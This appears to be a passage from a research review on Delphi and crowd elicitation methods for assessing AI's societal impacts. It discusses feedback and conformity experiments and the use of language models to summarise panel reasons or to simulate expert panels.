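Rating probability, desirability and importance on separate scales helps avoid a related confusion, between what participants expect and what they want. Only 9% of the European panel thought severe restrictions on large AI models were likely, but 48% thought they were desirable and 24% undesirable. On a single agreement scale, a low score could have come from someone who opposed the restrictions or from someone who wanted them but didn't expect governments to act.

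In the same study, citizen participation came last in a ranking of priorities for AI governance, although several panellists stressed its importance in their comments and the panel had rated new ways for citizens to take part as highly desirable. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that panellists ranked it low because it seemed hard to achieve. If so, the ranking combined judgments of importance and feasibility.

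However, separate scales don't help when people understand the item differently. In a comment on the question about restrictions, one panellist said that concentration of power was the major risk and that a focus on safety was insufficient. Someone who counts concentrated power as a safety issue would be answering a different question from this panellist on all three scales.

### The Policy Delphi and its price

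In 1970, Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi, which maps positions instead of seeking agreement. According to Ojanen and colleagues, he recommended a deliberately mixed panel. In the credit-scoring example, a Policy Delphi facilitator would report two positions, that the software does extreme harm and that it does little more harm than the people it replaces, without waiting for the three dissenters to approach the median. The report would give the reasons for each position and leave officials to judge which comparison matters for their decision.

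When a dispute about AI's impacts concerns values or definitions, listing the panel's positions works better than seeking consensus. It works less well for forecasts. If panellists agree on what would count as a million deaths from AI and disagree only about the probability, a list of positions is less useful than a well-calibrated estimate. Many of the MIT panel's questions involved both kinds of dispute, and a facilitator would need to settle the definitions before the estimates could be very informative.

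The European study shows the limits of this approach. Its map of opinions may leave out whole positions, because it draws on 29 people, few of them from industry, and only 12 took part in both rounds. Panellists also struggled with the ranking questions because they considered many of the options equally important, and the team dropped that format in round two.

Written comments were the most valuable part of the results and the hardest to use. The team received too much text to reproduce, so it reported themes and chose quotations to illustrate them. Selecting themes and quotations gives the facilitator the same power as merging items. A reader can see that panellists held different ideas of AI risk, but not how many held each one.

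Because the team fed back only general findings, panellists had little chance to learn that others used "risk" in a different sense, or to argue about which sense was more useful. A one-page list of the three or four most disputed terms, with rival definitions in panellists' own words, would have given both old and new participants something to respond to.

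## Do the findings carry over to large crowds of non-experts?

A facilitator can settle definitions with twenty specialists, or even 272, but would find it much harder with thousands of members of the public. Their views still matter because AI will affect them too, and they may notice effects that specialists miss. Researchers who want the public's view mostly use crowd elicitation, which means collecting anticipated impacts from many people recruited online, usually once and without feedback. This amounts to running only the open first round of a Delphi study.

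No researcher seems to have questioned a large crowd of non-experts repeatedly about AI's impacts. The evidence on feedback in crowds comes from trivia, logic puzzles and short-term forecasts.

### What crowds have said about AI

*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) reused ratings from a website that helps journalists find stories about algorithms in government. Between June 2019 and January 2022, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read short descriptions of 765 tools used by US public bodies. One tool scores the danger from hazardous waste sites, and another looks for fraud in Medicare, the public health insurance programme. For each tool, five workers rated how far they agreed that it could have negative impacts on society, and explained their rating.

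A third of the 3,825 explanations were too poor to use, for example because the worker had written only "it depends". Barnett and Diakopoulos sorted the rest into 21 topics using a program that groups texts by their wording. Three topics record only whether the tone was positive, neutral or negative, and the other 18 describe what the workers wrote about. The environment came up in 43% of explanations, efficiency in 26%, privacy in 25%, financial costs in 22% and children in under 1%. The researchers note that these shares partly reflect which tools were in the database. Many workers also weighed a tool's benefits against its harms, although the question mentioned only harms.

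The number of topics grew with the number of workers. On average, one worker raised three topics per tool, two together raised five, three raised 6.5, four raised 7.8 and five raised 8.7. Barnett and Diakopoulos attribute this to the variety of people in the crowd, but concede that they can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more responses.

A larger crowd helps most with impacts that few people would think of, though it can't name an impact that none of its members has heard of. If a share *p* of the public would mention an impact unprompted, the chance that at least one person in a random group of *n* mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an impact that one person in a hundred would mention, the chance is 5% with five people, 70% with 119 and over 99% with 500.

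Comparisons with expert lists show some of these gaps. Barnett and Diakopoulos checked their topics against six ethical concerns about algorithms that Mittelstadt and colleagues drew from the research literature. The workers clearly raised one of them, biased data, and touched on two others, weak evidence and unfair outcomes. They missed how hard it is to understand how an algorithm reaches its results, how algorithms can transform society, and how hard it is to trace who is responsible. Some of the gaps may come from the task, because the workers saw only a brief description of each tool and nobody asked them whom they would hold responsible.

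Kieslich and colleagues asked fewer people to do much more work, writing stories about generative AI and the news. In August and September 2023 they paid 156 residents of the European Union, split evenly between news consumers, content creators and technology developers, £11 each to write about 300 words. They discarded 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that looked rushed or machine-written, and analysed the remaining 119.

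News consumers, content creators and technology workers all wrote stories that worried about job losses, fake news and polarisation. News consumers wrote most about harm to well-being, such as depression after online harassment. Content creators concentrated on the quality of journalism, and the few stories about hacking came mainly from technology workers. Some stories described problems that Kieslich and colleagues had not found in expert lists, such as the dilemma of a journalist who distrusts AI but fears losing work without it.

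None of the 119 writers mentioned the environmental harm from running AI systems, which experts often list. The instructions had directed the writers towards the news, so they may have known about this harm without mentioning it. Environmental harm was also the risk that the fewest members of the MIT panel claimed to know, so specialists may overlook it to some extent too.

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, let people write about benefits as well as harms. They asked US residents for a story about the future effects of personal chatbots, and kept 106 of the stories. The table shows how many stories described each kind of impact, and a story could describe more than one.

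| | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable impacts | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Undesirable impacts | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

Almost all the benefits were personal, such as companionship, confidence and time saved at work. The harms were broader and included mass unemployment, the power of a few large companies and the spread of misinformation. One writer foresaw a falling birth rate and another the abandonment of religion.

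A Delphi facilitator would have to decide what to do with such rare answers. The 5% cut-off that Barrios and colleagues used would have removed the whole category of benefits to society, which appeared in five of the 106 stories (4.7%).

Neither sample was representative of the public. Of the 119 people in the news study, 106 were white and 84 had a degree. In the chatbot study, 59% of white writers described undesirable impacts, compared with 44% of the others. Kieslich and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory because the sample was small, but it is a reason to be careful about whose views are taken to represent the public's. Both samples were also smaller than the MIT panel of experts, so neither was a large crowd.

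The method has become more common. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) identifies 59 computing papers from the past decade that used imagined futures to explore new technologies. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and all but one of these appeared in 2022 or later. In Britain, Ipsos surveyed the public as well as its expert panel for its 2026 reports on AI skills.

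These studies ask only once, so the answers show what people thought before the group could influence them, as in the British expert study. But participants have all seen the news, and Kieslich and colleagues suggest that every group raised disinformation and job losses because these subjects dominate public debate. If half of a crowd names fake news, thousands of people may have reached that judgment independently, or they may have picked it up from a few widely read articles.

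### When a crowd sees its own answers

The average of many independent guesses is often accurate, because individual errors partly cancel out. In a large online experiment, *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, the crowd's answer beat about 65% of participants on an average question. It was also more consistent than individuals, even the best of whom sometimes did badly. Delphi feedback makes the guesses less independent, but it is meant to help people learn from one another.

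Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, tested that bargain in conditions close to a Delphi study, though with only 52 students. The students answered five questions ten times each, and before each new attempt they saw how the people they were connected to had answered. They chose between a right answer, a wrong answer and "I am not sure". A right answer earned 10 tokens, a wrong one nothing and "not sure" 6, so students who were unsure did better to say so than to guess. The table lists the questions from the one that fooled the most people to the one that fooled the fewest.

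| Question | Wrong at first | Not sure at first | Right at first | Right on tenth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cards must you turn over to test a rule? | 46% | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? | 35% | 24% | 41% | 60% |
| Is the Great Wall of China the only man-made object visible from the Moon? | 27% | 32% | 41% | 59% |
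| Does a picture contain more white or more black dots? | 16% | 59% | 25% | 82% |
| What is a certain film character called? | 8% | 55% | 37% | 78% |

Only a quarter of the students got the card puzzle and the dots question right at first. After ten attempts, 82% were right about the dots and 27% about the cards. Most students knew they couldn't count the dots, and the experimenters had announced that somebody in the room had been told the answer. The undecided students therefore watched for a signal and followed it. The card puzzle has a wrong answer that feels obviously right. Nearly half the students chose it with confidence, and the undecided had a misleading majority to follow.

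Across all five questions, about half of the people who first said they didn't know ended up right, compared with about a quarter of those who first gave a wrong answer. No comparison group answered ten times without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking longer.

A question about AI could be tricky in the same sense, with many people confidently wrong, if films or headlines have already given most people a vivid answer. The facilitator could not identify such a question, because nobody yet knows the right answer.

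Being able to check an answer also matters. Girard and colleagues describe an experiment by Rahwan and colleagues (2014) that used the same widget puzzle but had people type in a number. In three of its four connected networks, the right number came to dominate, even though the most common wrong one had at first been several times as popular. People who see "5 minutes" on the screen can work out that it is correct, but they can't verify another participant's estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe.

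Experiments with factual questions have produced conflicting results. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked people questions such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a given year, and varied how much they saw of one another's estimates. According to Girard and colleagues, seeing more made people more confident and their answers more alike, but made the group less accurate. Farrell (2011) replied that social influence benefits the individuals in a crowd. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) used different statistical tests and found that more feedback led to better group answers.

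Part of this dispute is about whether the accuracy of the group's average or of its individual members matters more. Suppose the truth is 40 and two people guess 0 and 100. They are wrong by 40 and 60, while their average, 50, is wrong by 10. If they exchange views and both move to 50, the average is no better, but each person is now wrong by only 10. The exchange helps a ministry a good deal if it wants a better-informed public, but not if it wants the best forecast.

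Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) studied whether a group's accuracy depends on who influences whom. They recruited people on the web for an "Intelligence Game" and randomly assigned them to positions in networks. Each person answered alone, then revised their answer after seeing the answers of the people they were linked to. When influence was spread evenly, the group's estimate became more accurate even as members' answers became more alike. When the links ran through a central member, the group's estimate was more likely to get worse.

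Delphi feedback resembles the even network because every answer counts equally towards the median, which is encouraging for anonymous crowds. But the facilitator can't control what people see outside the survey, where a few famous executives and critics reach almost everyone who will be asked about AI.

Granovskiy (2015) found that social information gave a small but significant gain in accuracy on questions with answers between 0% and 100%, such as the proportion of Americans who are left-handed. People's guesses tended to be too close to 50%. The people with the worst answers were often the closest to 50%, and when they moved towards the group's average, that average moved away from 50%.

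Something similar could happen with estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, since 50% is a natural answer for a person who has no idea. Feedback showing an average of 10% would pull such answers down. This would look like learning, but in a crowd of non-experts the others may have guessed lower without knowing any more.

Listing impacts is a different task from estimating a number, and *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) treats collective problem-solving and the wisdom of the crowd as separate fields. People who see the list so far may build on it, or they may stop looking for new ideas. Girard and colleagues cite simulations by Lazer and Friedman (2007) in which fast information sharing led groups to settle too early on poor solutions to hard problems, and online experiments by Mason and Watts (2012) that showed the opposite. Until somebody tests this on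 AI's impacts, collecting everyone's ideas before showing any of them is safer.

### Too many reasons to read

Sharing panellists' written reasons seems to improve accuracy more than sharing averages does, but a large crowd would write too much for each person to read. *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues, reports that national technology surveys in the Delphi tradition, whose participants are meant to be experts, have had 4,309 panellists in Japan, 5,450 in South Korea and nearly 3,000 in China. If each Korean panellist wrote 40 words on a single question, reading it all at 240 words a minute would take 15 hours. The facilitator of a large crowd therefore has to send back numbers, a summary or a sample.

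Belton and colleagues studied how many reasons one person can handle. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether the United States and China would resume trade talks. Participants then read 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 other answers with a reason for each, as if they belonged to groups of 7 to 19, and could change their own answers. The other answers came from people who had done the task earlier, so the researchers could study group size without assembling groups.

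Participants rated how demanding the task was on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The median was 53, about the same as for ordinary computer work in earlier studies, and it didn't rise with group size. Belton and colleagues conclude that groups of up to 19 don't overload people.

The result is limited because the larger groups supplied more text but few new arguments. Where opinions were most diverse, participants read three different reasons for "yes" and three for "no", repeated as needed, so someone who read 18 answers saw six distinct reasons. In the least diverse condition, all the answers on one side gave the same reason in different words. Participants in groups of 19 found the task about seven points more demanding when the reasons were diverse. The researchers made several comparisons after seeing the data, including this one, so the difference could be due to chance. Reasons about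 AI's effects on a whole society would probably be longer and more varied than reasons about trade talks.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, used what appears to be the same experiment to test whether more reasons lead to better answers. They call a change of opinion "virtuous" if it makes the answer more accurate. People changed their answers less often in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, and more often again in groups of 13 to 19. The differences were small, and even at the peak people changed little more than one answer in ten. Neither group size nor diversity had a measurable effect on accuracy, because changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced.

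The design may partly explain why accuracy did not improve. Whatever a participant answered, two-thirds of the answers they saw disagreed with theirs. The majority view therefore gave no clue to the correct answer, and only the written reasons could help. Most participants started out right on eight of the ten questions, so a real summary of the group's answers would have pushed unsure participants toward the correct answer on those questions. The experiment is good evidence that people resist a majority that disagrees with them, but weaker evidence about how real feedback affects accuracy.

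Researchers know little about the effect of group size because studies have used too few groups. Bolger and colleagues calculate that comparing real Delphi groups of five and nine would take 60 groups of each size, or 840 people. Boje and Murnighan had at most seven groups of each kind, and Brockhoff had one panel of each size.

A facilitator with a crowd of thousands could show each participant a random sample of reasons, since a median alone conveys none of them. If one person in twenty makes an important point, a sample of 18 reasons has about a 60% chance of including it, so about 3,000 people in a crowd of 5,000 would see it.

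The order in which people see the sampled reasons matters too. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, studied Stack Exchange, a group of websites where users answer one another's questions and vote for the best answers. Their results suggest that users rely on cues such as an answer's place in the list and how much of the screen it fills, rather than weighing all the answers. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) measured the effect of position in a controlled version of such a site. A slight change in the order could raise an answer's chance of being chosen by up to 30%, largely because people had so much to process. If a facilitator showed everyone the same reasons at the top, the people who wrote them would have far more influence than the rest of the crowd. The facilitator can avoid this by shuffling the order for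 each person.

Reasons can also be useful when no participant reads them. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) describes a neural network that predicted the answers to forecasting questions from people's forecasts and their written reasons. It was right more than twice as often as a weighted vote on the hardest quarter of the questions, but did slightly worse on the rest. A facilitator couldn't simply switch between the two methods, because nobody knows in advance which questions are hard, but the result suggests that a crowd's reasons contain information missing from its votes.

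Another solution is to break the crowd into small groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. After answering alone, people formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. The average of a few groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's individual answers.

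The groups of five met face to face, so their members were not anonymous, and they answered questions whose answers one member might partly remember. A group of five discussing AI's impacts could still pool experience. For example, a nurse and a benefits claimant could compare what an automated system did to each of them, but nobody could show that the group's forecast had improved.

### Real-time Delphi and the first to answer

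People recruited online are hard to bring back for a second round. A real-time Delphi avoids this problem because it has no rounds. *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* (Quirke, Battin and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the classical method in a randomised trial. The participants were 222 parents, clinicians and researchers, who were choosing outcomes for trials of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function in newborn babies.

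In the real-time version, a participant rated an outcome from 1 to 9 without seeing any other ratings. The page then refreshed to show bar charts of how parents, clinicians and researchers had each rated it, and the participant could change the rating then or come back later to revise it. In the classical version, participants saw the same kind of chart only at the start of rounds two and three.

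| | Real-time Delphi | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 92 (83%) | 60 (54%) |
| Time the survey was open | 14 weeks | 20 weeks |

The real-time survey lost far fewer people, which would matter even more with a crowd that has no professional interest in the results. But fewer of its participants changed their ratings after seeing the charts, and most kept their first answers. The two methods led to different decisions on 26 of the 92 outcomes. It's unclear from the trial how many of these differences came from the method, because nearly half of the people had left the three-round version by the end, and two groups using the same method would also have disagreed on some outcomes near the threshold.

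A real-time survey may also give extra weight to the people who answer first, since everyone who comes later sees their answers. In an invented example, 111 people take part, as in each half of the trial, and the first 17 answer before there is any feedback. Everyone after them has an opinion of their own, but moves it a fraction *w* of the way towards the average so far. The answer of the *n*th person then multiplies the combined weight of all the earlier opinions in the average by

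1 − (1 − *w*)/*n*.

If nobody moves, the first 17 people supply 15% of the final average, the same as their share of the group. That rises to 19% if everyone after them moves a tenth of the way, and to 33% if everyone after them moves 40% of the way.

To guard against this, Quirke and colleagues chose the first 17 participants so that parents, clinicians and researchers were all represented, and invited them back once the charts had filled up. Among people who changed a rating, those who joined later still ended closer to the group's final average than those who joined early. Latecomers saw an average that had nearly settled, while early participants saw one that would still move, so the difference needn't mean that latecomers were more deferential.

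When a crowd is recruited through a public link, the first people to answer are likely to be the keenest, and on AI they may also be the most worried or the most enthusiastic. Events can also make early answers outdated. If a major accident happens in week ten of a 14-week survey, the charts will still consist mostly of opinions that people formed before it. Some early answers may also be junk. The researchers in the crowd studies threw out between a fifth and a third of what they received, including some text that was probably machine-written, before anyone else saw it. A real-time survey would show such answers to the next participant unless the facilitator could filter them at once.

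### Which findings carry over

Each of the main Delphi findings depends on a condition that large crowds may not meet. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the evidence above, because nobody has directly tested whether the findings hold when crowds assess AI's impacts.

| Finding from Delphi research | Condition it rests on | Does the condition hold for a crowd asked about AI? |
|---|---|---|
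| Answers converge after feedback | Participants see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own | Yes, if the study gives feedback. Most crowd studies of AI do not |
| The group's answer becomes slightly more accurate | Better-informed people change their answers less than others | Doubtful. On tricky questions, people who are confidently wrong also hold firm, and few in the crowd may know much about the future of AI |
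| Reasons and facts help more than averages | People read the reasons and learn something from them | Only in part. Each person can read a sample, and many reasons may repeat the same news stories |
| Gains level off after about three rounds | Most participants stay to the end | Unlikely. A real-time survey keeps more people, but may favour early answers |
| Separate feedback for each group shows where groups disagree | Each group has enough members | Yes, if the facilitator recruits for it. This is a crowd's main advantage over a panel with nine people from AI companies |
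| The make-up of the panel changes the result | Groups hold different views | Yes. People in different jobs name different impacts, and online samples are not a cross-section of the public |
| Anonymity encourages criticism | Members could otherwise identify and judge one another | Mostly not. Strangers online have less to fear, and hiding identities makes false answers harder to catch |
| More participants name more impacts | Participants know different things | Yes for effects that people meet in daily life. No for effects that hardly anyone outside the field has heard of |
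| Agreement on a rating shows a shared view | Everyone reads the question in the same way | Less often than on an expert panel, because people from more varied backgrounds read it with no chance to ask what it means |

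## Can language models summarise the feedback or stand in for the panel?

Thousands of participants write more reasons than anyone can read, and questioning even a few dozen experts can take months. Language models may ease both problems. A facilitator can use one to summarise the panel's reasons between rounds, answer the questionnaire alongside the human panellists, or replace the panel. Researchers can check a summary against the panel's comments and a forecast against later events, but they can check a simulated opinion about what matters only by asking real people.

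### Summaries written by a model

In the MIT study, panellists saw one another's written comments below a summary drafted by a language model. Saeri and colleagues publish an example from the third round, about the risk that AI systems will pursue their own goals. It condenses 12 comments into about 150 words.

About 100 of those words describe experts who expect serious harm or doubt that mitigations will work, and about 25 describe experts who think AI has no goals of its own. Phrases such as "skepticism dominates" and "multiple experts" come without numbers, so a panellist can't tell whether nine of the twelve were worried or only four. The last sentence divides the panel into those who find the risk unlikely but potentially catastrophic and those who find it implausible. This leaves out the experts in the first sentence, who predicted substantial to severe harm. Readers who skim will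 think either that the panel is alarmed or that nobody considers the risk likely, depending on whether they read the beginning or the end.

Panellists could read the comments themselves, but the number of comments gave them good reason not to. The average panellist knew about eight risks and, at 12 comments per risk, had nearly 100 to read on severity alone. Saeri and colleagues say they reviewed and verified everything a model produced, which should catch invented quotations but may miss a slant in emphasis. They describe no group that saw the comments without the summaries, so the study can't show whether the summaries changed anyone's ratings.

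Human facilitators can also slant a summary. But when one model writes the summaries for all 24 risks, any tendency it has, such as ending on a neat contrast between two camps, can recur in every one.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) records a case in which a summary changed an answer, although its panellists were language models too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 played five cybersecurity experts, who had to estimate the average ransom from successful attacks once criminals had some help from AI. Their briefing said that 30% of victims currently pay, and that those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. One expert started from $550,000 and answered $575,000. The other four multiplied the two figures to get about $165,000, and answered between $170,000 and $180,000. The wording allowed either reading, but the researchers had intended the experts to start from $550,000, as a human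 panel had done.

The model acting as mediator then reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was notably higher. It couldn't explain the gap, because no panellist's written reasons gave its starting figure. The high panellist cut its answer to $275,000, saying it had been "an outlier on the high side". The new figure fits neither reading of the question. In a parallel panel running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the panellist in the same position kept its answer and suggested that the others were confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

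The numbers in the mediator's summary were accurate, so the damage came from the reason it left out. Two simulated panellists can't show how often this happens to people. But people do follow misleading feedback, as the transport planning class did when it saw a fake histogram.

One safeguard is to let opposing sides check the wording. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes an AI-assisted dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Representatives of both sides jointly reviewed every message and question before participants saw it. They also reviewed the statements put to a final vote and the results. A Delphi facilitator could ask one panellist from each camp to approve a summary before sending it out, consulting them separately to preserve their anonymity.

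### A model among the experts

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could support a small expert panel. Google funded the work and employed both researchers.

They began by giving Gemini the questions behind six published sets of expert conclusions, on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and low back pain. They told it to use only public sources from before the experts had met or published. According to the results section, Gemini fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions (95%), but the discussion section gives 84% of 32 items for what seems to be the same test. Both figures may overstate the model's ability. All six sets had appeared by 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Pro existed, so it may have learned the conclusions in training, and telling it to use only earlier sources wouldn't have erased them.

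Six sleep specialists rated 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini's answer fell in the same band (agree, neutral or disagree) as the majority's on 19 of them. The exception concerned a newer class of sleeping drugs. Gemini endorsed them without reservation, while the specialists were wary because long-term data were lacking. The score of 19 out of 20 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the majority chose "agree". If the majority had agreed with 18 of the statements, a respondent who always ticked "agree" would have scored 90%.

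In the last stage, two panels of six coaches and academics rated statements about endurance running and strength training, with Gemini as an extra respondent. They answered only once, so this was a survey rather than a Delphi study in the usual sense. Speed and Metwally chose a single round to get detailed reasons without forcing convergence. They say this also avoided the fatigue and dropouts of longer studies. They report consensus on 92% of the running statements, and their counts imply consensus on all 159 strength training statements. Only 60 of those 159 reached strong consensus, which required at least 75% agreement and shared reasons. Another 94 reached "conditional consensus", meaning the ratings varied but the facilitator judged the reasons compatible.

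Much therefore depended on the facilitator, who prepared the questionnaires with Gemini's help, chose its sources, wrote its prompts and judged whether its answers matched the experts'. Speed and Metwally reply that a single facilitator is normal in Delphi research and that they fixed the categories in advance. They also want other researchers to repeat the test with several facilitators.

In the insomnia test, the specialists often based their arguments on experience or practicality, but Gemini's output never included such arguments. Speed and Metwally conclude that a model should supply evidence for experts to interpret, not replace them. They also credit Gemini with helping to clarify disagreements, but they ran no comparable panel without it.

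A panel on AI's impacts would face the same limit, because a model can summarise published research on automated benefit decisions but has no experience of being refused a benefit.

### Replacing the panel

Lorenz and Fritz replace both the panel and the facilitator with language models. They write a question and a briefing, then give several copies of one model different personas, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. Each copy produces an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons without seeing the others' answers. A model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The copies then revise or confirm their estimates, and the researchers take the mean or the median. Rerunning a human study of ransomware this way with GPT-5.1 cost $11 and took 11 minutes, whereas a three-round human study usually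 takes three or four months.

Lorenz and Fritz needed questions with known answers to score their panels, so they used three published benchmarks of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked the panels to estimate it from the other results and short descriptions of the agents. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other agents |
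|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between the models' estimates and the true results ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The models don't seem to have simply remembered the results, because they were off by 13 to 19 points when asked to recall Cybench results without a briefing. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on Cybench and CyberGym. The estimates therefore drew on what the models knew about the agents.

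These scores come from a single round without feedback, so they show that the models estimate well, but not that a mediator and a second round improve the estimates. The panels were also overconfident, since their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. On CyberGym they did worst when the hidden agent was better than every agent in the briefing. Questions about AI's future effects usually require this kind of extrapolation.

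Lorenz and Fritz also reran three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with AI's help, and their estimates had differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of one panel's. The gaps were much bigger on open-ended counts and distant dates. For the number of criminal groups that would use ransomware if they had the most capable AI, given a baseline of 10, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175.

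Researchers can easily rerun a simulated panel when they doubt a question's wording. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the ransom question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. This suggests using simulated panels to pilot questionnaires, but cautiously. The human experts had read the original question as intended, so wording that confuses a model may be clear to people, and vice versa.

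### Fifty copies, one model

Agreement among five human experts is evidence partly because they trained in different places and have made different mistakes, whereas five copies of a model share the same training. Lorenz and Fritz measured, in percentage points, how much difference the personas made on the ransomware questions.

| What differs between two panellists | Gap in round one | Gap after mediation |
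|---|---|---|
| The persona, on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The model, with the same persona | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Mediation removed most of the small disagreement between personas but left the disagreement between models almost unchanged. A facilitator who ran only one model would see the panel converge without learning that another model disagreed.

A simple formula shows why adding copies helps so little. Suppose that every panellist is equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* panellists is then as accurate as the average of

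*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.9, a panel of 50 is worth 1.1 independent panellists. If *ρ* is 0.3, a panel of five is worth 2.3. These correlations are invented, but the direction is clear: a few panellists who make different mistakes can be more useful than many who make the same ones.

Agreement among copies can still be somewhat informative. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) gave 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini expert roles and asked them 100 forecasting questions from Metaculus. The questions had opened after the model's training data ended and had since resolved. The copies tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, though the result just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Barrett and colleagues suggest that when a model has few reliable patterns to draw on, its copies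 use different fragments of what it learned. Close agreement would then be a sign that the model has a consistent pattern, but that pattern could be a common mistake in its training data.

Their final forecast also gave extra weight to the copies that changed their answers least. Among Dalkey's students, those who changed least had usually been more accurate at the start. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so there is much less reason to expect the ones that changed least to know more.

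A model's revised answer is also weak evidence that it was persuaded. Across both rounds, about half of the reasons given by Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panellists cite the panel's mean or its feedback, so nearly all the second-round reasons must do so. Fewer than 1% of the human experts' reasons do. Lorenz and Fritz reply that the human answers converged too and that people don't write down why. A model may also change an answer because the prompt seems to ask for a change. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), an experiment that surveys language models before and after a discussion, the second questionnaire includes an instruction to "update" their ratings.

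Lorenz and Fritz accept that the final spread of a simulated panel is a poor measure of uncertainty. They recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at disagreement between different models. Using several models is an improvement, though models trained on much the same text may share mistakes. Companies have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, which should make fewer errors, but 50 copies of a better model would still share its errors.

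### Who can say what counts as an impact?

In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) used a simulated panel to explore the more open question of how generative AI might develop. They gave copies of GPT-4o-mini random nationalities, educations and careers. Over five rounds, another copy turned the panel's replies into rating questions, and the ratings into new open questions.

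Bertolotti and Mari ran the study 12 times, with five or 15 simulated experts. Geopolitical tension and the need for collaboration came up in all 12 runs, economic disparities between countries in 11, sustainability in three and privacy in two. Agreement across 12 runs of one model is much weaker evidence of what experts think than agreement across 12 separate human panels would be. Bertolotti and Mari ask whether the recurring themes came from their opening questions or from the model's own preferences, and they leave the question open.

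Job losses are not among the 14 headings used to sort the results, although news consumers, content creators and technology workers all raised the subject in their stories about AI and the news. Those writers had a different task, so this is only weak evidence of a blind spot. But a facilitator who relied on the simulated panel alone could not have noticed the gap.

Bertolotti and Mari argue that simulated panellists never tire or drop out and that the same study can run many times, but they don't claim that the model matches human experts. They concede that a persona may not override the biases a model acquired in training. They also note that the model's knowledge ended in October 2023, more than a year before the study, and suggest supplying it with recent documents. They consider the bandwagon effect negligible because the panellists don't differ in strength of personality, but the simulated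 expert who cut its ransom estimate because the figure was an outlier is a counterexample.

Better documents would make a simulated panel better informed, but its answers would still only be predictions of what real people would say. If a woman who lost her benefits says that the right to appeal matters most, that is evidence of what affected people value, whereas the same answer from a model playing her has to be checked with real claimants. Lorenz and Fritz also cite research in which simulated survey respondents matched people's answers on average, but their individual answers varied too little. A panel with too little variety is especially likely to miss impacts that only a few people have experienced.

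Lorenz and Fritz claim much less for their method. They recommend it for "estimating specified quantities from a supplied evidence package", and accept that good benchmark scores can't prove its estimates of unobservable risks are right. Someone must also specify the quantity first, such as total or extra deaths in the kidney formula example.

A model could still help with that first step by suggesting impacts the panel has overlooked. The facilitator would do best to collect the panel's ideas before showing the model's, and to label the model's suggestions so nobody mistakes them for another panellist's experience. Panellists could then reject any they don't recognise as impacts.

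## How can a study tell learning from conformity?

A person's revised answer is almost as hard to interpret as a language model's. A panellist who moves from 9 to 7 may have learned something from the others (informational influence), may not want to stand out (normative influence), or may just have ticked a different box the second time. Researchers have mostly tested feedback, reasons and names in separate experiments. The hypothetical study below combines them so that each explanation predicts a different result.

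### Before anyone sees the group

A national audit office wants to know how AI in public services will affect people over the next five years. It recruits 750 people, divided equally among benefit claimants, caseworkers, officials, software developers and researchers. The study takes about five months.

| Weeks | What participants do | What the office fixes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Name impacts alone, without a list | A record of every suggestion in its original wording |
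| 4–7 | Comment on a draft list, its definitions and some borderline cases | 20 impacts and their definitions |
| 8–10 | Rate the harm from each impact from 1 to 9, in private | The first-round answers |
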